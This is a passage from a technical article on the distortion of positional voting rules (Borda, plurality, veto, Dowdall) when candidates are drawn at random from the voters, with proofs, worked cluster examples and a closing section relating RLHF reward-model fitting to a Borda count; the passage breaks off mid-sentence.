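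If the worst contest has a distortion slightly below 3, say 3 − δ for a small δ, the population has nearly the shape just described, and the expected distortion is at most 3/2 + 9√δ. If no contest comes that close to 3, the earlier bound gives at most 2 − δ/2. At δ = 1/326 the two limits are almost equal, at about 1.9985. The 1/652 is the value of δ/2 at this point, so it comes from balancing two rough estimates and is not evidence that the true value is close to 2.

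| How the candidates are chosen | Worst case on a line | Worst case in any space |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the worst positions | 3 | 3 |
| Independent draws from any one distribution | 2 | 2 |
| Independent draws from the voters | 1.1716 | between 1.5 and 1.9985 |

Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the true value in the last cell is 3/2, based on extensive computer experiments and proofs for two special cases, when all locations are equally far apart and when one location has half the voters. Bad examples tend to have one or both of these features, but nobody has proved that the worst example must have either. The 2021 survey by Anshelevich and colleagues gives the value as between 1.5 and 2. Cheng and colleagues still listed it as open in the slides for a 2022 talk, and it appears to have stayed open since.

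In metric spaces other than the line, drawing the two candidates from the voters has only been proven to reduce the worst-case distortion by about 0.0015. If the conjecture is right, the reduction is 0.5.

### Voting or drawing lots

Cheng and colleagues connect their results to lottocracy, the idea of filling public offices by lottery. In their model, a lottery picks two citizens and the voters choose between them, which might answer the worry that a purely random choice could put someone incompetent in office. They warn that the model is far too simple to settle whether lottocracy is a good idea.

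The vote does not always improve on the lottery. In the hub example, a citizen picked at random comes from the hub half the time, so the average social cost is about 0.75. If two random citizens stand for election, a hub candidate wins only when both come from the hub. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average cost rises to about 0.875. On the worst line, holding the vote raises the average cost from 0.828 to 0.854. Expected distortion misses some of this loss because it is measured only against the other candidate on the ballot. An election between two outlying candidates counts as perfect, although either is twice as far from the voters as someone from the hub.

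These are the worst populations, and the vote helps in more ordinary ones. If the voters are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average distance from the voters is 0.667 for one randomly drawn voter, 0.583 for the winner of a vote between two randomly drawn voters, and 0.5 for the median voter.

Majority voting also does well when voters' utilities are random instead of based on their positions in a space. For two alternatives, *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) proves that majority vote is the best rule for both expected distortion and expected welfare, whatever the distribution of utilities. The proof shows that an alternative's expected performance improves with each additional voter who ranks it first. This does not hold in the hub example, because the voters on the losing side all care a great deal about the result and those on the winning side hardly care.

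## Which positional rules have bounded distortion when many candidates are drawn from the voters?

Positional rules differ only when there are three or more candidates. In *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates*, Cheng and colleagues give a test for whether a positional rule has bounded distortion when many candidates are drawn from the voters. The Borda count passes, as does a rule under which each voter approves a fixed share of the candidates. Plurality, veto and k-approval with a fixed k fail.

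Each rule that passes has its own constant that bounds its expected distortion for every population, space and number of candidates. For a rule that fails, the worst expected distortion grows without bound as the number of candidates increases.

### Short slates are safe under any rule

Cheng and colleagues prove that when m candidates are drawn from the voters, the expected distortion is at most m + 1 under any voting rule.

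Let ô be the point in the space with the lowest social cost, whether or not anyone stands there, and let H(r) be the share of voters farther than r from ô. The area under H is the voters' average distance from ô:

$$c(\hat o) = \int_0^\infty H(r)\,dr$$

The winner can be farther than r from ô only if some candidate is. Each candidate is drawn from the voters, so this has probability at most mH(r). Integrating over r, the winner's expected distance from ô is at most m·c(ô). By the triangle inequality, the winner's social cost is at most c(ô) plus its distance from ô, so its expected social cost is at most (m + 1)c(ô). No candidate has a lower social cost than ô, so the expected distortion is at most m + 1.

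The proof doesn't use the ballots, so the bound holds even for a rule that always elects the worst candidate. With three candidates and 1,000 voters, it still lowers veto's limit from 1,999 to 4 when the candidates are representative.

### The test for long slates

Take a number y between 0 and 1, and let Y be y(m − 1) rounded up, which is roughly a share y of the candidates. The main theorem of Cheng and colleagues is that a positional rule has bounded expected distortion if and only if some fixed y satisfies the following inequality for every m above some threshold:

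$$y\sum_{k=0}^{Y-1}\bigl(g_m(k)-g_m(Y)\bigr) \;>\; (1-y)\sum_{k=m-Y}^{m-1}\bigl(1-g_m(k)\bigr)$$

The number of voters n does not appear, because only shares of the population matter.

The inequality compares a large group, containing a share y of the voters and Y of the candidates, with one candidate outside it. On the left, the group's voters rank their own Y candidates in the top places and the outsider immediately below. The sum is the total number of points by which those Y candidates lead the outsider on such a ballot. On the right, the other voters cast the worst ballots for the group, with the outsider first and the group's candidates in the last Y places. The sum there is the total number of points by which the group's candidates trail the outsider. If the left side is larger, the group's candidates outscore the outsider on average, so at least one of them beats the outsider.

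Dividing both sides by Y makes the inequality easier to use. As in the elections with split votes and decoys, T is the average number of points for the top Y places and B is the average for the bottom Y places. The inequality becomes

$$y\,\bigl(T-g_m(Y)\bigr) \;>\; (1-y)\,(1-B)$$

which is the same as y/(1 − y) > R(Y), where R is the ratio from Skowron and Elkind's family of bad elections. When candidates can stand anywhere, a rule is safe only if R(z) is small for every number z of candidates on the majority's side. With representative candidates, a majority that contains 95% of the voters also supplies about 95% of a long slate. The decoy election had 95% of the voters on one side and only one of the 20 candidates, and this combination becomes extremely unlikely.

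### Limit scoring rules

Checking the inequality for every m is awkward and usually unnecessary. Let x be the relative place on the ballot, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. The limit scoring rule g(x) is the limit of the points given to place x as m grows. For Borda, g(x) = 1 − x. For plurality, g(x) is 1 at the top and 0 everywhere else.

Some rules have no limit, such as one that uses Borda for an even number of candidates and plurality for an odd number. Cheng and colleagues know of no positional rule in use with this problem. When the limit exists, they prove a corollary with three cases:

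- If g takes at least two different values strictly between the top and the bottom, the expected distortion is bounded.
- If g has a single value there and it is below 1, the expected distortion is unbounded.
- If that single value is 1, the limit does not settle the matter, and the full inequality is necessary.

The table applies this to the common rules. Its middle columns give the two sides of the divided inequality for 20 candidates and y = 0.8, so Y = 16.

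| Rule | g(x) between top and bottom | Left side | Right side | Expected distortion as m grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | unbounded |
| 3-approval | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | unbounded |
| Dowdall | 0 | 0.13 | 0.19 | unbounded |
| Veto | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | unbounded |
| Approval of the top half | 1, then 0 from the middle down | 0.50 | 0.13 | bounded |
| Borda | 1 − x | 0.36 | 0.12 | bounded |

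The Dowdall rule, which Nauru uses, is the harmonic rule (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). After scaling, every place except the last gets a positive score, but on a long ballot almost all of the drop in score happens within the first few places. A candidate halfway down a ballot of 1,000 gets about a thousandth of a point, so the limit is the same as plurality's.

One pair of values for m and y can't decide whether a rule passes, since the same y has to work for all large m. For Borda with many candidates, T − g(Y) approaches y/2 and 1 − B approaches 1 − y/2, so the inequality becomes

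$$\frac{y^2}{2} > (1-y)\left(1-\frac y2\right)$$

The right side expands to 1 − 3y/2 + y²/2, so Borda satisfies the inequality exactly when y > 2/3.

For plurality, T is 1/Y and both g(Y) and B are 0, so the inequality is y > (1 − y)Y. The left side stays below 1, while the right side grows with the number of candidates. At y = 0.99, plurality satisfies the inequality with up to 99 candidates and fails with 100 or more. A larger y allows more candidates, but for any fixed y the inequality fails once there are enough of them.

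Under veto, the group's voters give the outsider as many points as their own candidates when Y < m − 1, which holds for any fixed y and large m. The left side is then 0 and the right side is positive, so veto fails.

The corollary follows from the same comparison. If g drops somewhere between the top and the bottom, the large group's average lead on its own ballots stays above a fixed amount, while the right side has a factor of 1 − y, which we can make arbitrarily small by choosing y close to 1. If g is flat at some value below 1, the group's lead on its own ballots shrinks to zero, but its deficit on the other ballots does not. If g is flat at 1, both shrink to zero, and the outcome depends on which shrinks faster.

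A small change to veto shows why the third case needs the full inequality. Suppose the points fall in equal steps from 1 at the top to 1 − ε in the second-to-last place, with 0 for the last place. If ε is 1/√m, the limit is still 1 everywhere except at the bottom, but the rule passes at y = 0.8, even though with 10,000 candidates the points fall only from 1 to 0.99 before the last place. If ε is 1/m², the slope is too small and the rule fails.

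### What a verdict leaves open

A rule with unbounded distortion can still have modest distortion when there are few candidates, and the distortion of a bounded rule can approach a high limit as the number of candidates, m, grows. The distinction between 3-approval and approval of the top half only makes sense as m grows, because with six candidates they are the same rule.

The theorem also gives no growth rate for the rules with unbounded distortion. Cheng and colleagues say that simple changes to their proof show that the distortion of plurality, veto and fixed k-approval grows in proportion to m, which matches the general limit of m + 1. Their slides from talks in 2018 and 2022 list the same rate for Dowdall, although the paper shows only that its distortion is unbounded. That rate appears too high, because an average over random slates can't exceed Skowron and Elkind's worst-case limit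 for Dowdall, which grows only as fast as m/√(ln m).

### Why a distant candidate cannot win

The proof that passing the test is enough uses two balls centered at ô. The inner ball has a radius r large enough that the ball contains at least a share μ of the voters, where μ is a chosen value close to 1. The outer ball has radius 3r.

A voter in the inner ball is at most r from ô, so she is at most 2r from every candidate in the inner ball. A candidate outside the outer ball is more than 3r from ô, so more than 2r from her. She therefore ranks every candidate in the inner ball above every candidate outside the outer ball.

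Since the candidates are drawn from the voters, most candidates on a long slate will usually come from the inner ball. The test then applies, with the inner ball as the large group and a candidate beyond the outer ball as the outsider. The inner candidates outscore the outsider on average, so the outsider cannot win. The winner may still come from the region between the two balls, but the proof only requires the winner to be within 3r of ô.

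In the real election, unlike in the test, a voter in the inner ball may rank some outside candidates above some inner ones. This pushes the inner candidates down the ballot, perhaps to positions where the points barely decrease from one to the next. Cheng and colleagues show that a rule satisfying the inequality at y also satisfies a stronger one, which allows for this shift, if we shrink the group's complement to a sixth of its size.

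The share of inner candidates also varies from draw to draw, and a slate might by chance contain many distant candidates. Even if such slates are rare, an extremely distant winner could still raise the average a great deal. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeat the argument for every larger radius r. They use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, to show that the chance of too many candidates outside the inner ball is at most H(r)/(1 − μ). The same limit applies to the chance of a winner beyond 3r, and it falls with the share of voters who live that far out.

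We can now add up the winner's expected distance from ô. Let r̂ be the smallest radius for which the inner ball contains a share μ of the voters. Distances up to 3r̂ contribute at most 3r̂, and those beyond contribute at most 3c(ô)/(1 − μ), because the area under H is c(ô). At least a share 1 − μ of the voters are r̂ or more from ô, so c(ô) is at least (1 − μ)r̂, and r̂ is at most c(ô)/(1 − μ). The winner's expected social cost is then at most

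$$\left(1+\frac{6}{1-\mu}\right)c(\hat o)$$

The paper has 4 instead of 6 because its last integral omits a factor of 3 when going from r to 3r. This doesn't affect the theorem, since μ depends only on the voting rule and any fixed number works.

For a rule that fails the test, Cheng and colleagues construct a population in which a large group splits its votes among its own candidates, so a candidate from a small, distant group wins.

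### The published bounds for Borda

The general proof gives a poor constant. Borda satisfies the inequality at y = 2/3 for every m, but allowing for shifted places and uneven draws requires an inner ball with about 98% of the voters, which gives a limit of about 295.

Cheng and colleagues report that an adapted proof gives much better bounds on Borda's expected distortion, at most 16 for every space and every m, and at most 10 when m is large enough. They state both bounds in their conclusion without proof, and the version published in 2018 doesn't include a proof either. For up to 15 candidates, the bound of 16 follows from the general bound of m + 1.

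The bound for large m is easy to reconstruct. Borda's points fall in equal steps, so moving the inner candidates and the outsider down the ballot by the same number of places leaves the difference in their points unchanged, and the test needs no correction for shifted places. When m is very large, the share of candidates in the inner ball is also almost exactly the share of voters there. The test at y just above 2/3 therefore applies directly, with two thirds of the voters in the inner ball.

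The other third are at least r̂ from ô, so c(ô) is at least r̂/3, and r̂ is at most 3c(ô). The winner is within three times this radius, or 9c(ô). Adding c(ô) for the voters' own distance from ô gives

$$c(w) \le (1 + 3\cdot 3)\,c(\hat o) = 10\,c(\hat o)$$

The ball must actually contain slightly more than two thirds of the voters, and unlucky draws raise the average a little, but both corrections approach zero as m grows.

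These are upper bounds, so there may be no population for which Borda does ten times worse than the best candidate. The proof is loose because it assumes that the winner is at the edge of the outer ball and that everyone outside the inner ball votes in the most harmful way.

### A tighter bound

A more direct argument, which Cheng and colleagues do not give, lowers the limit to 5. A candidate's Borda score is the share of comparisons the candidate wins. Every comparison between two candidates produces one win, so the candidates' scores average exactly 1/2, and the winner's score p is at least 1/2.

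Pick a random voter i and a random candidate x other than the winner w. With probability p, the voter ranks w above x, and then w is no farther from her than x is:

$$d(i,w) \le d(i,x) \le d(i,\hat o) + d(\hat o,x)$$

Going from ô to w by way of this voter gives

$$d(\hat o,w) \le d(\hat o,i)+d(i,w) \le 2\,d(i,\hat o)+d(\hat o,x)$$

Let a be the average distance of the other candidates from ô. We average the last inequality over all pairs of a voter and a candidate, but count the left side only when the voter prefers w to the candidate. This gives p·d(ô, w) ≤ 2c(ô) + a.

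In the remaining pairs, a share 1 − p of the total, all we know is that d(i, w) is at most d(i, ô) + d(ô, w). Putting the two kinds of pair together,

$$c(w) \le c(\hat o) + a + (1-p)\,d(\hat o,w) \le 3\,c(\hat o)+2a$$

The last step works because 1 − p is no larger than p.

This inequality holds for any slate, random or not, but it gives a small bound on Borda's distortion only when the candidates' average distance from ô is not much larger than the voters'. In the decoy election with 20 candidates, a was about 1.9 and c(ô) was about 0.05, so the inequality did not rule out a very bad winner. When the candidates are drawn from the voters, each candidate's expected distance from ô is c(ô), and the limit is 3 + 2 = 5.

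There is a small correction for short slates, because a leaves out the winner, who is at least c(w) − c(ô) from ô. Taking this into account, Borda's expected distortion is at most

$$5-\frac{6}{m+1}$$

for every m. With 20 candidates this is about 4.7, compared with Borda's worst case of 39 when candidates can stand anywhere.

The argument does not work for plurality because the winner may win far fewer than half of its comparisons. In the split-vote election with 20 candidates, the winner came last on 95% of the ballots.

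### How bad Borda can still be

A version of the hub example from the two-candidate case shows that the limit cannot fall below 3. The distances stay the same, but just under two thirds of the voters are at the hub and the rest are spread over the outlying places. Tiny differences in position within the hub make the voters there disagree about which hub candidate is best. Nearly everyone agrees on the best outlying candidate, w, because of tiny differences among the outlying places.

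With a long slate, about two thirds of the candidates come from the hub. Voters at the hub rank w just below all the hub candidates, so on their ballots w beats a third of the slate. Outlying voters rank w first. If exactly two thirds of the voters were at the hub, the Borda score of w would be

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot 1=\tfrac59$$

A typical hub candidate beats two thirds of the slate on hub ballots and one third on outlying ballots, for a score of 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3, which is also 5/9. With slightly fewer voters at the hub, w wins.

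A hub candidate's average distance from the voters is 1/3, because a third of the voters are away from the hub. The winner is about 1 away from nearly everyone, so the distortion is about 3. Nearly every long slate from this population produces such a winner. For long slates, Borda's largest expected distortion is therefore between 3 and 5.

A bounded rule can still have a high limit, as the same layout shows. Suppose each voter approves 1% of a very long slate, and just over 1% of the voters live in the outlying places and all approve w. The hub voters spread their approvals evenly over the hub candidates, so each hub candidate gets approval from about 1% of the population, and w narrowly wins. The hub candidates' social cost is about 0.01 and the winner's is about 1, so the distortion is about 100. Approving 1% of the candidates counts as bounded because this figure stays near 100 however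 long the slate becomes. If each voter approves half of the slate, the same construction produces a distortion of 2.

The upper bound of 5 holds in any metric space. It also applies without a random draw when a group chooses one of its own members and everyone is a candidate, because the candidates' average distance from ô then equals the voters'. Cembrano and Shahkarami study this situation on a line but give no bound for Borda.

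### Rules that need no help from the candidates

Copeland and Plurality Matching guarantee distortion of at most 5 and 3, respectively, on any slate. Drawing the candidates from the voters bounds Borda's distortion too, but there is no proof that Borda then does better than rules whose distortion is bounded on any slate. Cheng and colleagues list as an open question how well non-positional rules perform with representative candidates.

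Borda's worst case also depends on voters who rank without error, as Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show. They leave the candidates in arbitrary positions but make each ballot partly random. In their main model, voter i ranks candidate A above candidate B with probability

$$\frac{d(i,B)^\theta}{d(i,A)^\theta+d(i,B)^\theta}$$

A larger θ means more reliable rankings. With many voters, Borda's distortion is bounded if θ is at most 2, and grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ) if θ is above 2. At θ = 4 it grows in proportion to the square root of m, compared with 2m − 1 when voters make no errors.

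In the decoy election, for instance, voters would order w and the nearly identical decoys roughly at random, so w would fall below about half of the decoys and lose most of its advantage. The improvement does not extend to plurality, whose distortion still grows in proportion to m. Plurality Veto's distortion never exceeds 3 when rankings are exact, but Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that it grows at least as fast as m^(1/(1 + θ)) under random voting.

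## Why do plurality and veto fail even with candidates drawn from the voters?

Plurality and veto fail because a large group of voters can divide its support among its own candidates while a small, distant group agrees on one. Drawing the candidates from the voters doesn't prevent this, because the large group then supplies most of the candidates, which divides its support further.

No rule's expected distortion can exceed the general limit of m + 1, and no lower limit holds for every rule. Suppose a tiny share β of the voters live at one point and the rest live at another. A candidate from the smaller group is then, on average, (1 − β)/β times as far from the voters as a candidate from the larger group. A fraction of about mβ of all slates includes someone from the smaller group. A rule that always elects the worst candidate has a distortion of about 1/β on those slates and 1 on the rest,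 so its expected distortion is close to m + 1.

Plurality and veto are not that perverse, since a candidate from the small point still needs the highest score to win. But when there are many candidates, very few voters are enough to give it that score.

### Twenty candidates in two clusters

Suppose that 80% of the voters and 16 of the 20 candidates are in a large cluster, and the rest are in a small one. Any two people are about 1 apart if they are in the same cluster and about 10 apart if they are not. Tiny differences in distance determine how voters rank the candidates within each cluster.

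Voters in the large cluster rank their own 16 candidates first but disagree about the order, so each of the 16 appears equally often in each of the top 16 places. All voters rank the four small-cluster candidates in the same order, so the small cluster's favorite is 17th for large-cluster voters and first for small-cluster voters. Small-cluster voters rank the large cluster's 16 candidates last and also disagree about their order, so each appears equally often in each of the bottom 16 places.

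The table shows the average points per voter. In each sum, the first term comes from the large cluster's voters and the second from the small cluster's.

| Rule | Each large-cluster candidate | Small cluster's favorite | Winning cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | small |
| Veto | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15/16 = 0.9875 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | small |
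| Dowdall | 0.8 × 0.170 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.145 | 0.8 × 0.009 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.207 | small |
| Borda | 0.8 × 0.605 + 0.2 × 0.395 = 0.563 | 0.8 × 0.158 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.326 | large |
| Approval of the top half | 0.8 × 10/16 + 0.2 × 6/16 = 0.575 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | large |

The social cost of a small-cluster candidate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2, and that of a large-cluster candidate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Plurality, veto and Dowdall therefore have a distortion of about 2.9 in this election, while Borda and top-half approval have a distortion of 1.

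Plurality ignores everything below first place, including the fact that 80% of the voters rank the winner below 16 other candidates. Veto counts only last places, and every voter in the large cluster puts the least popular small-cluster candidate last. The other three small-cluster candidates, including the favorite, tie for first under veto because nobody puts them last. Each large-cluster candidate scores slightly lower because a few distant voters put it last.

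Dowdall gives points for lower places, but too few. On a large-cluster ballot, a typical large-cluster candidate gets 0.170 points and the favorite gets 0.009, a lead of 0.16. On a small-cluster ballot, the favorite leads by 0.95. The large cluster has four times as many ballots, but under Dowdall that isn't enough to offset the favorite's larger lead. It is enough under Borda, where the corresponding leads are 0.45 and 0.61.

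In this example, the winner under k-approval also depends on k. For k up to 3, the small cluster's favorite wins, as under plurality. At k = 4 there is a tie, and for k from 5 to 16 a large-cluster candidate wins. From k = 17 upwards, the large cluster's voters also have to approve the small cluster's favorite, though it is far from them, and it wins again.

A random slate will not always have exactly four small-cluster candidates, but the outcome rarely depends on the exact number. Plurality elects someone from the small cluster whenever the slate includes at least one candidate from there, except in very rare slates with almost nobody from the large cluster. Almost 99% of draws include at least one. Veto needs at least two small-cluster candidates, so that one can take the last places, and about 93% of draws include at least two. Borda would elect a small-cluster candidate only if at least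 14 of the 20 candidates came from the small cluster, which happens about twice in a million draws.

### Longer slates need fewer dissenters

When a fifth of the voters are in the small cluster, the distortion stays below 4 no matter how far apart the clusters are. Higher distortion requires the small cluster to hold a smaller share of the voters, which a longer slate makes possible.

Cheng and colleagues claim that the distortion of plurality, veto and fixed k-approval grows in proportion to m. They leave out the calculation, but two clusters of voters are enough to show this growth. Under plurality, each candidate from the large cluster gets about 1/m of the first-place votes, so a small cluster with slightly more than 1/m of the voters can elect its favorite if it has a candidate on the slate. The chance that all m candidates come from the large cluster is close to 1/e, so the small cluster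 has a candidate in about 63% of draws. If the clusters are extremely far apart, the distortion in those draws is about m, so the average is about 0.63m.

Under k-approval, each candidate in the large cluster gets approval from about k/m of the voters, so the small cluster must be k times as large as under plurality to win, and the harm is only m/k. But a larger cluster is also more likely to have a candidate.

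Under veto, the small cluster's favorite can win with very few supporters. It does so when a second candidate from its cluster takes the large cluster's last-place votes and the small cluster's voters spread theirs over all the large-cluster candidates. Shrinking the small cluster makes the winner worse but makes the cluster less likely to have a second candidate. Average distortion is highest when the small cluster has about 1.8/m of the voters.

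| Rule | Voters in the small cluster | Chance that it wins | Distortion when it wins | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | just over 1/m | 63% | m | 0.63m |
| 3-approval | just over 3/m | 95% | 0.33m | 0.32m |
| Veto | 1.8/m | 54% | 0.56m | 0.30m |

For long slates, these are approximate lower bounds on the expected distortion in the worst population. The general limit of m + 1 is the upper bound. With 1,000 candidates, plurality's worst expected distortion is therefore between about 630 and 1,001.

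### The construction for any rule that fails

Cheng and colleagues need a population in which random slates reliably split the large cluster's support to prove that every rule failing their test has unbounded distortion. They divide the large cluster's voters equally among m³ locations, so two candidates rarely come from the same location. They draw the distance between each pair of locations at random from the range 1 to 2. The voters at each location therefore rank the cluster's candidates in a random order, and no candidate gets much more than an equal share of any position on the ballot.

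Each location in the small cluster has a number between 1 and 2, and the distance between two of its locations is the smaller of their numbers. The candidate with the lowest number is therefore nearest, or tied for nearest, to everyone in the cluster. A voter in the large cluster is also nearer to that candidate than to any other in the small cluster, because the distance between a large-cluster location and a small-cluster location with number x is

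$$s + \frac{x}{4} + \text{a tiny term}$$

where s is a large number. The tiny term makes the small cluster's voters disagree about the distant candidates. Cheng and colleagues cut the small cluster into equal parts, one for every possible ordering of the large cluster's locations, and choose the tiny terms so that each part ranks the large cluster in its own order. Veto depends on this. If the small cluster's voters all put the same candidate last, the other large-cluster candidates would have no last places at all and could tie with the favorite.

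At least half of all slates have a fair number of candidates from each cluster and no awkward coincidences. On those slates, a rule that fails the test gives the small cluster's favorite more points than it gives any large-cluster candidate. In the proof, s = 1 + 1/β, where β is the small cluster's share of the voters, so the winner's cost grows roughly as 1/β while a large-cluster candidate's cost stays below 3. Choosing a small enough β makes the expected distortion as large as we like.

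The last step of the published proof wrongly takes the winner to be at least s + 1 from the large cluster's voters. Since x is between 1 and 2, the distance is only about s + 1/4 to s + 1/2. Using s + 1/4 lowers the lower bound on the winner's cost by 3(1 − β)/4. The proof divides that bound by 3, so the distortion on the bad slates falls by at most 1/4, and the lower bound on the average falls by at most 1/8. The lower bound on the average can still be made as large as we like, so the theorem holds.

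Nearly the same thing happens to plurality on a line, so its failure doesn't depend on such a strange, high-dimensional space. Suppose the large cluster is spread evenly over a short interval and everyone in the small cluster is at a single distant point. Candidates at that point are tied in distance, and under the model, voters at the same location must break ties in the same way, so the small cluster's voters all vote for the same candidate. In the large cluster, a candidate gets the voters who are nearer to it than to its neighbors. Because the gaps between random candidates are uneven, the candidate with the most votes there gets a share of up to about (ln m)/m instead of 1/m. A small cluster of that size still wins almost every time, so plurality's expected distortion on a line grows at least in proportion to m/ln m.

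### Between constant and proportional to m

Cheng and colleagues think their proof could, with some effort, yield the missing growth rates for unbounded rules if the large group's share y varied with m.

The two-cluster calculation gives lower bounds on distortion. If each voter approves √m of the m candidates, about 1/√m of the voters approve each large-cluster candidate. A small cluster slightly bigger than that can elect its favorite, so the expected distortion grows at least as fast as √m. With 10,000 candidates and 100 approvals per voter, the expected distortion can approach 100.

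Under Dowdall, a large-cluster candidate's average score is about (ln m)/m, because the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about ln m and are split among the cluster's candidates. A small cluster with about that fraction of the voters wins, so the distortion grows at least in proportion to m/ln m. Dowdall's true rate is therefore between this and Skowron and Elkind's upper bound of m/√(ln m), and is slightly slower than plurality's.

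### Ordinary populations

These populations are all designed to make a rule fail. On a less contrived population, plurality can be mediocre without getting worse as the slate grows. Suppose the voters are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The plurality winner is the candidate with the widest gap between its neighbors, and on a long slate that candidate can be almost anywhere on the line. Its average distance from the voters is then about 0.667, the same as for a voter picked at random, compared with 0.5 for a candidate in the center, so the expected distortion approaches 1.33. With about twenty candidates it is somewhat higher, because the two outermost candidates have no rival on one side and win more often than the others.

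Veto is nearly useless when voters and candidates lie on a line, because every voter's farthest candidate, the one they veto, is either the leftmost or the rightmost. The other m − 2 candidates tie for first, and the tie-breaking rule determines the winner. Borda, by contrast, elects a candidate near the center, and its distortion approaches 1.

Plurality and veto also do poorly in simulations, even with very few candidates. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) compared 54 rules in three-candidate elections generated in six ways, two of them from survey data. It measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total utility when voters were sincere. Most rules had very similar scores, but plurality and veto were among the few that scored poorly. *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?* (Tideman and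 Plassmann, 2014) used a spatial model that can reproduce the statistical structure of real election data. Of the 14 rules it compared, plurality, veto and Bucklin tended to choose the best candidate least often.

Neither result shows how much worse the wrong winners were, which matters for the most striking simulation. In *Regularizing the Veto Core*, Rossi (2026) placed 400 voters in four clusters around the center of a square and scattered 40 candidates evenly across the square. In 500 trials, the three rules that concentrate their points near the top of the ballot (plurality, the harmonic rule, and one whose points halve at each place) never elected the best candidate. Borda and the binomial rule, which with 40 candidates is close to approving the top half, did well. The three top-heavy rules also fail Cheng and colleagues' test, which Borda and the binomial rule pass.

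However, Rossi's best candidates are near the center of the square, where there are almost no voters, so a slate drawn from the voters would rarely include them. The loss is also smaller than a reader might infer from "never". Judging by the clusters' positions, a candidate in the middle of one cluster is, on average, only about a fifth farther from the voters than a candidate at the center of the square.

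*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) likewise finds that plurality is among the worst rules in polarised electorates and does worse than Borda in some less divided ones. This is weaker evidence because the candidates' positions were chosen by hand.

Averaging over random elections does not guarantee low distortion, though. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that average distortion can still grow in proportion to m when each voter's utilities are random and there is no underlying space. In the example behind the proof, each utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, so a typical election has only about one voter who values any candidate, and the rankings contain almost no sign of who that voter is. Ordinary electorates are nothing like this, but the example shows that average distortion depends on the distribution of preferences.

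### Drawing the winner in proportion to points

Splitting a group's support does much less harm if a lottery picks the winner, with each candidate's chance proportional to their points. In the 20-candidate example, the 16 large-cluster candidates each have 5% of the first places, or 80% together. Under plurality, the lottery's expected cost is therefore 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 8.2 = 3.88, and the distortion falls from 2.9 to about 1.4. Under veto, the same change lowers the distortion to about 1.3. Under Borda, it raises the distortion from 1 to about 1.2, because the lottery sometimes picks a small-cluster candidate who would otherwise have lost.

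*Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, by Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, studies lotteries of this kind using utilities that sum to 1 for each voter instead of distances. In its experiments on synthetic data, the lotteries almost always did significantly better than deterministic rules. For distances, *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) reports simulations with 5 to 15 candidates in which the average distortion of every lottery tested was well below its worst case. One of those lotteries picks a random voter's first choice, which is the same as drawing a candidate with probability proportional to first-place votes.

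## When do annotators' comparisons amount to a Borda count?

Training a language model on human comparisons ranks its possible responses exactly as a Borda count would if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and the fitted model can give each response its own score. Borda's expected distortion stays bounded when the candidates come from the voters, so it matters how closely real training meets these conditions.

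The annotators are the voters in this election. The candidates are usually several responses to one prompt, so each prompt has its own slate. They can also be whole models, as on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by having people choose between the chatbots' answers.

### How developers collect rankings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, to the annotators' choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores.

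*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

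Unlike typical voters, InstructGPT's annotators were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test and followed detailed instructions about what to value. Even so, two annotators agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time, the rate expected if every pair of responses split the annotators 84% to 16%.

For a more recent project, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their own preferences. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI doesn't name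 a voting rule, and its aim was to revise the Spec, not to pick a winning response.

A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), did combine the rankings. To test whether criteria written by the participants could predict which responses people prefer, it built a single crowd ranking for each prompt. It averaged each response's place across all the annotators' rankings and sorted the responses by that average. This is a Borda count, although the paper does not call it one, because Borda points fall by the same amount with each place. The criteria ordered about three quarters of the pairs of responses in the same way as the crowd ranking.

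### Why fitting a reward model counts Borda points

Most developers do not average places. They split the rankings into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers option a to option b depends on the difference between their utilities:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u(a)-u(b))\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The factor β, called the temperature, sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher utility. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the choices become certain. When a developer fits one reward r to everybody's data, β only changes the scale of r, so we can write r for β times the utility.

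Let p(a, c) be the share of annotators who prefer a to c. If they compare all pairs equally often and the data are plentiful, the best-fitting rewards are those that maximize

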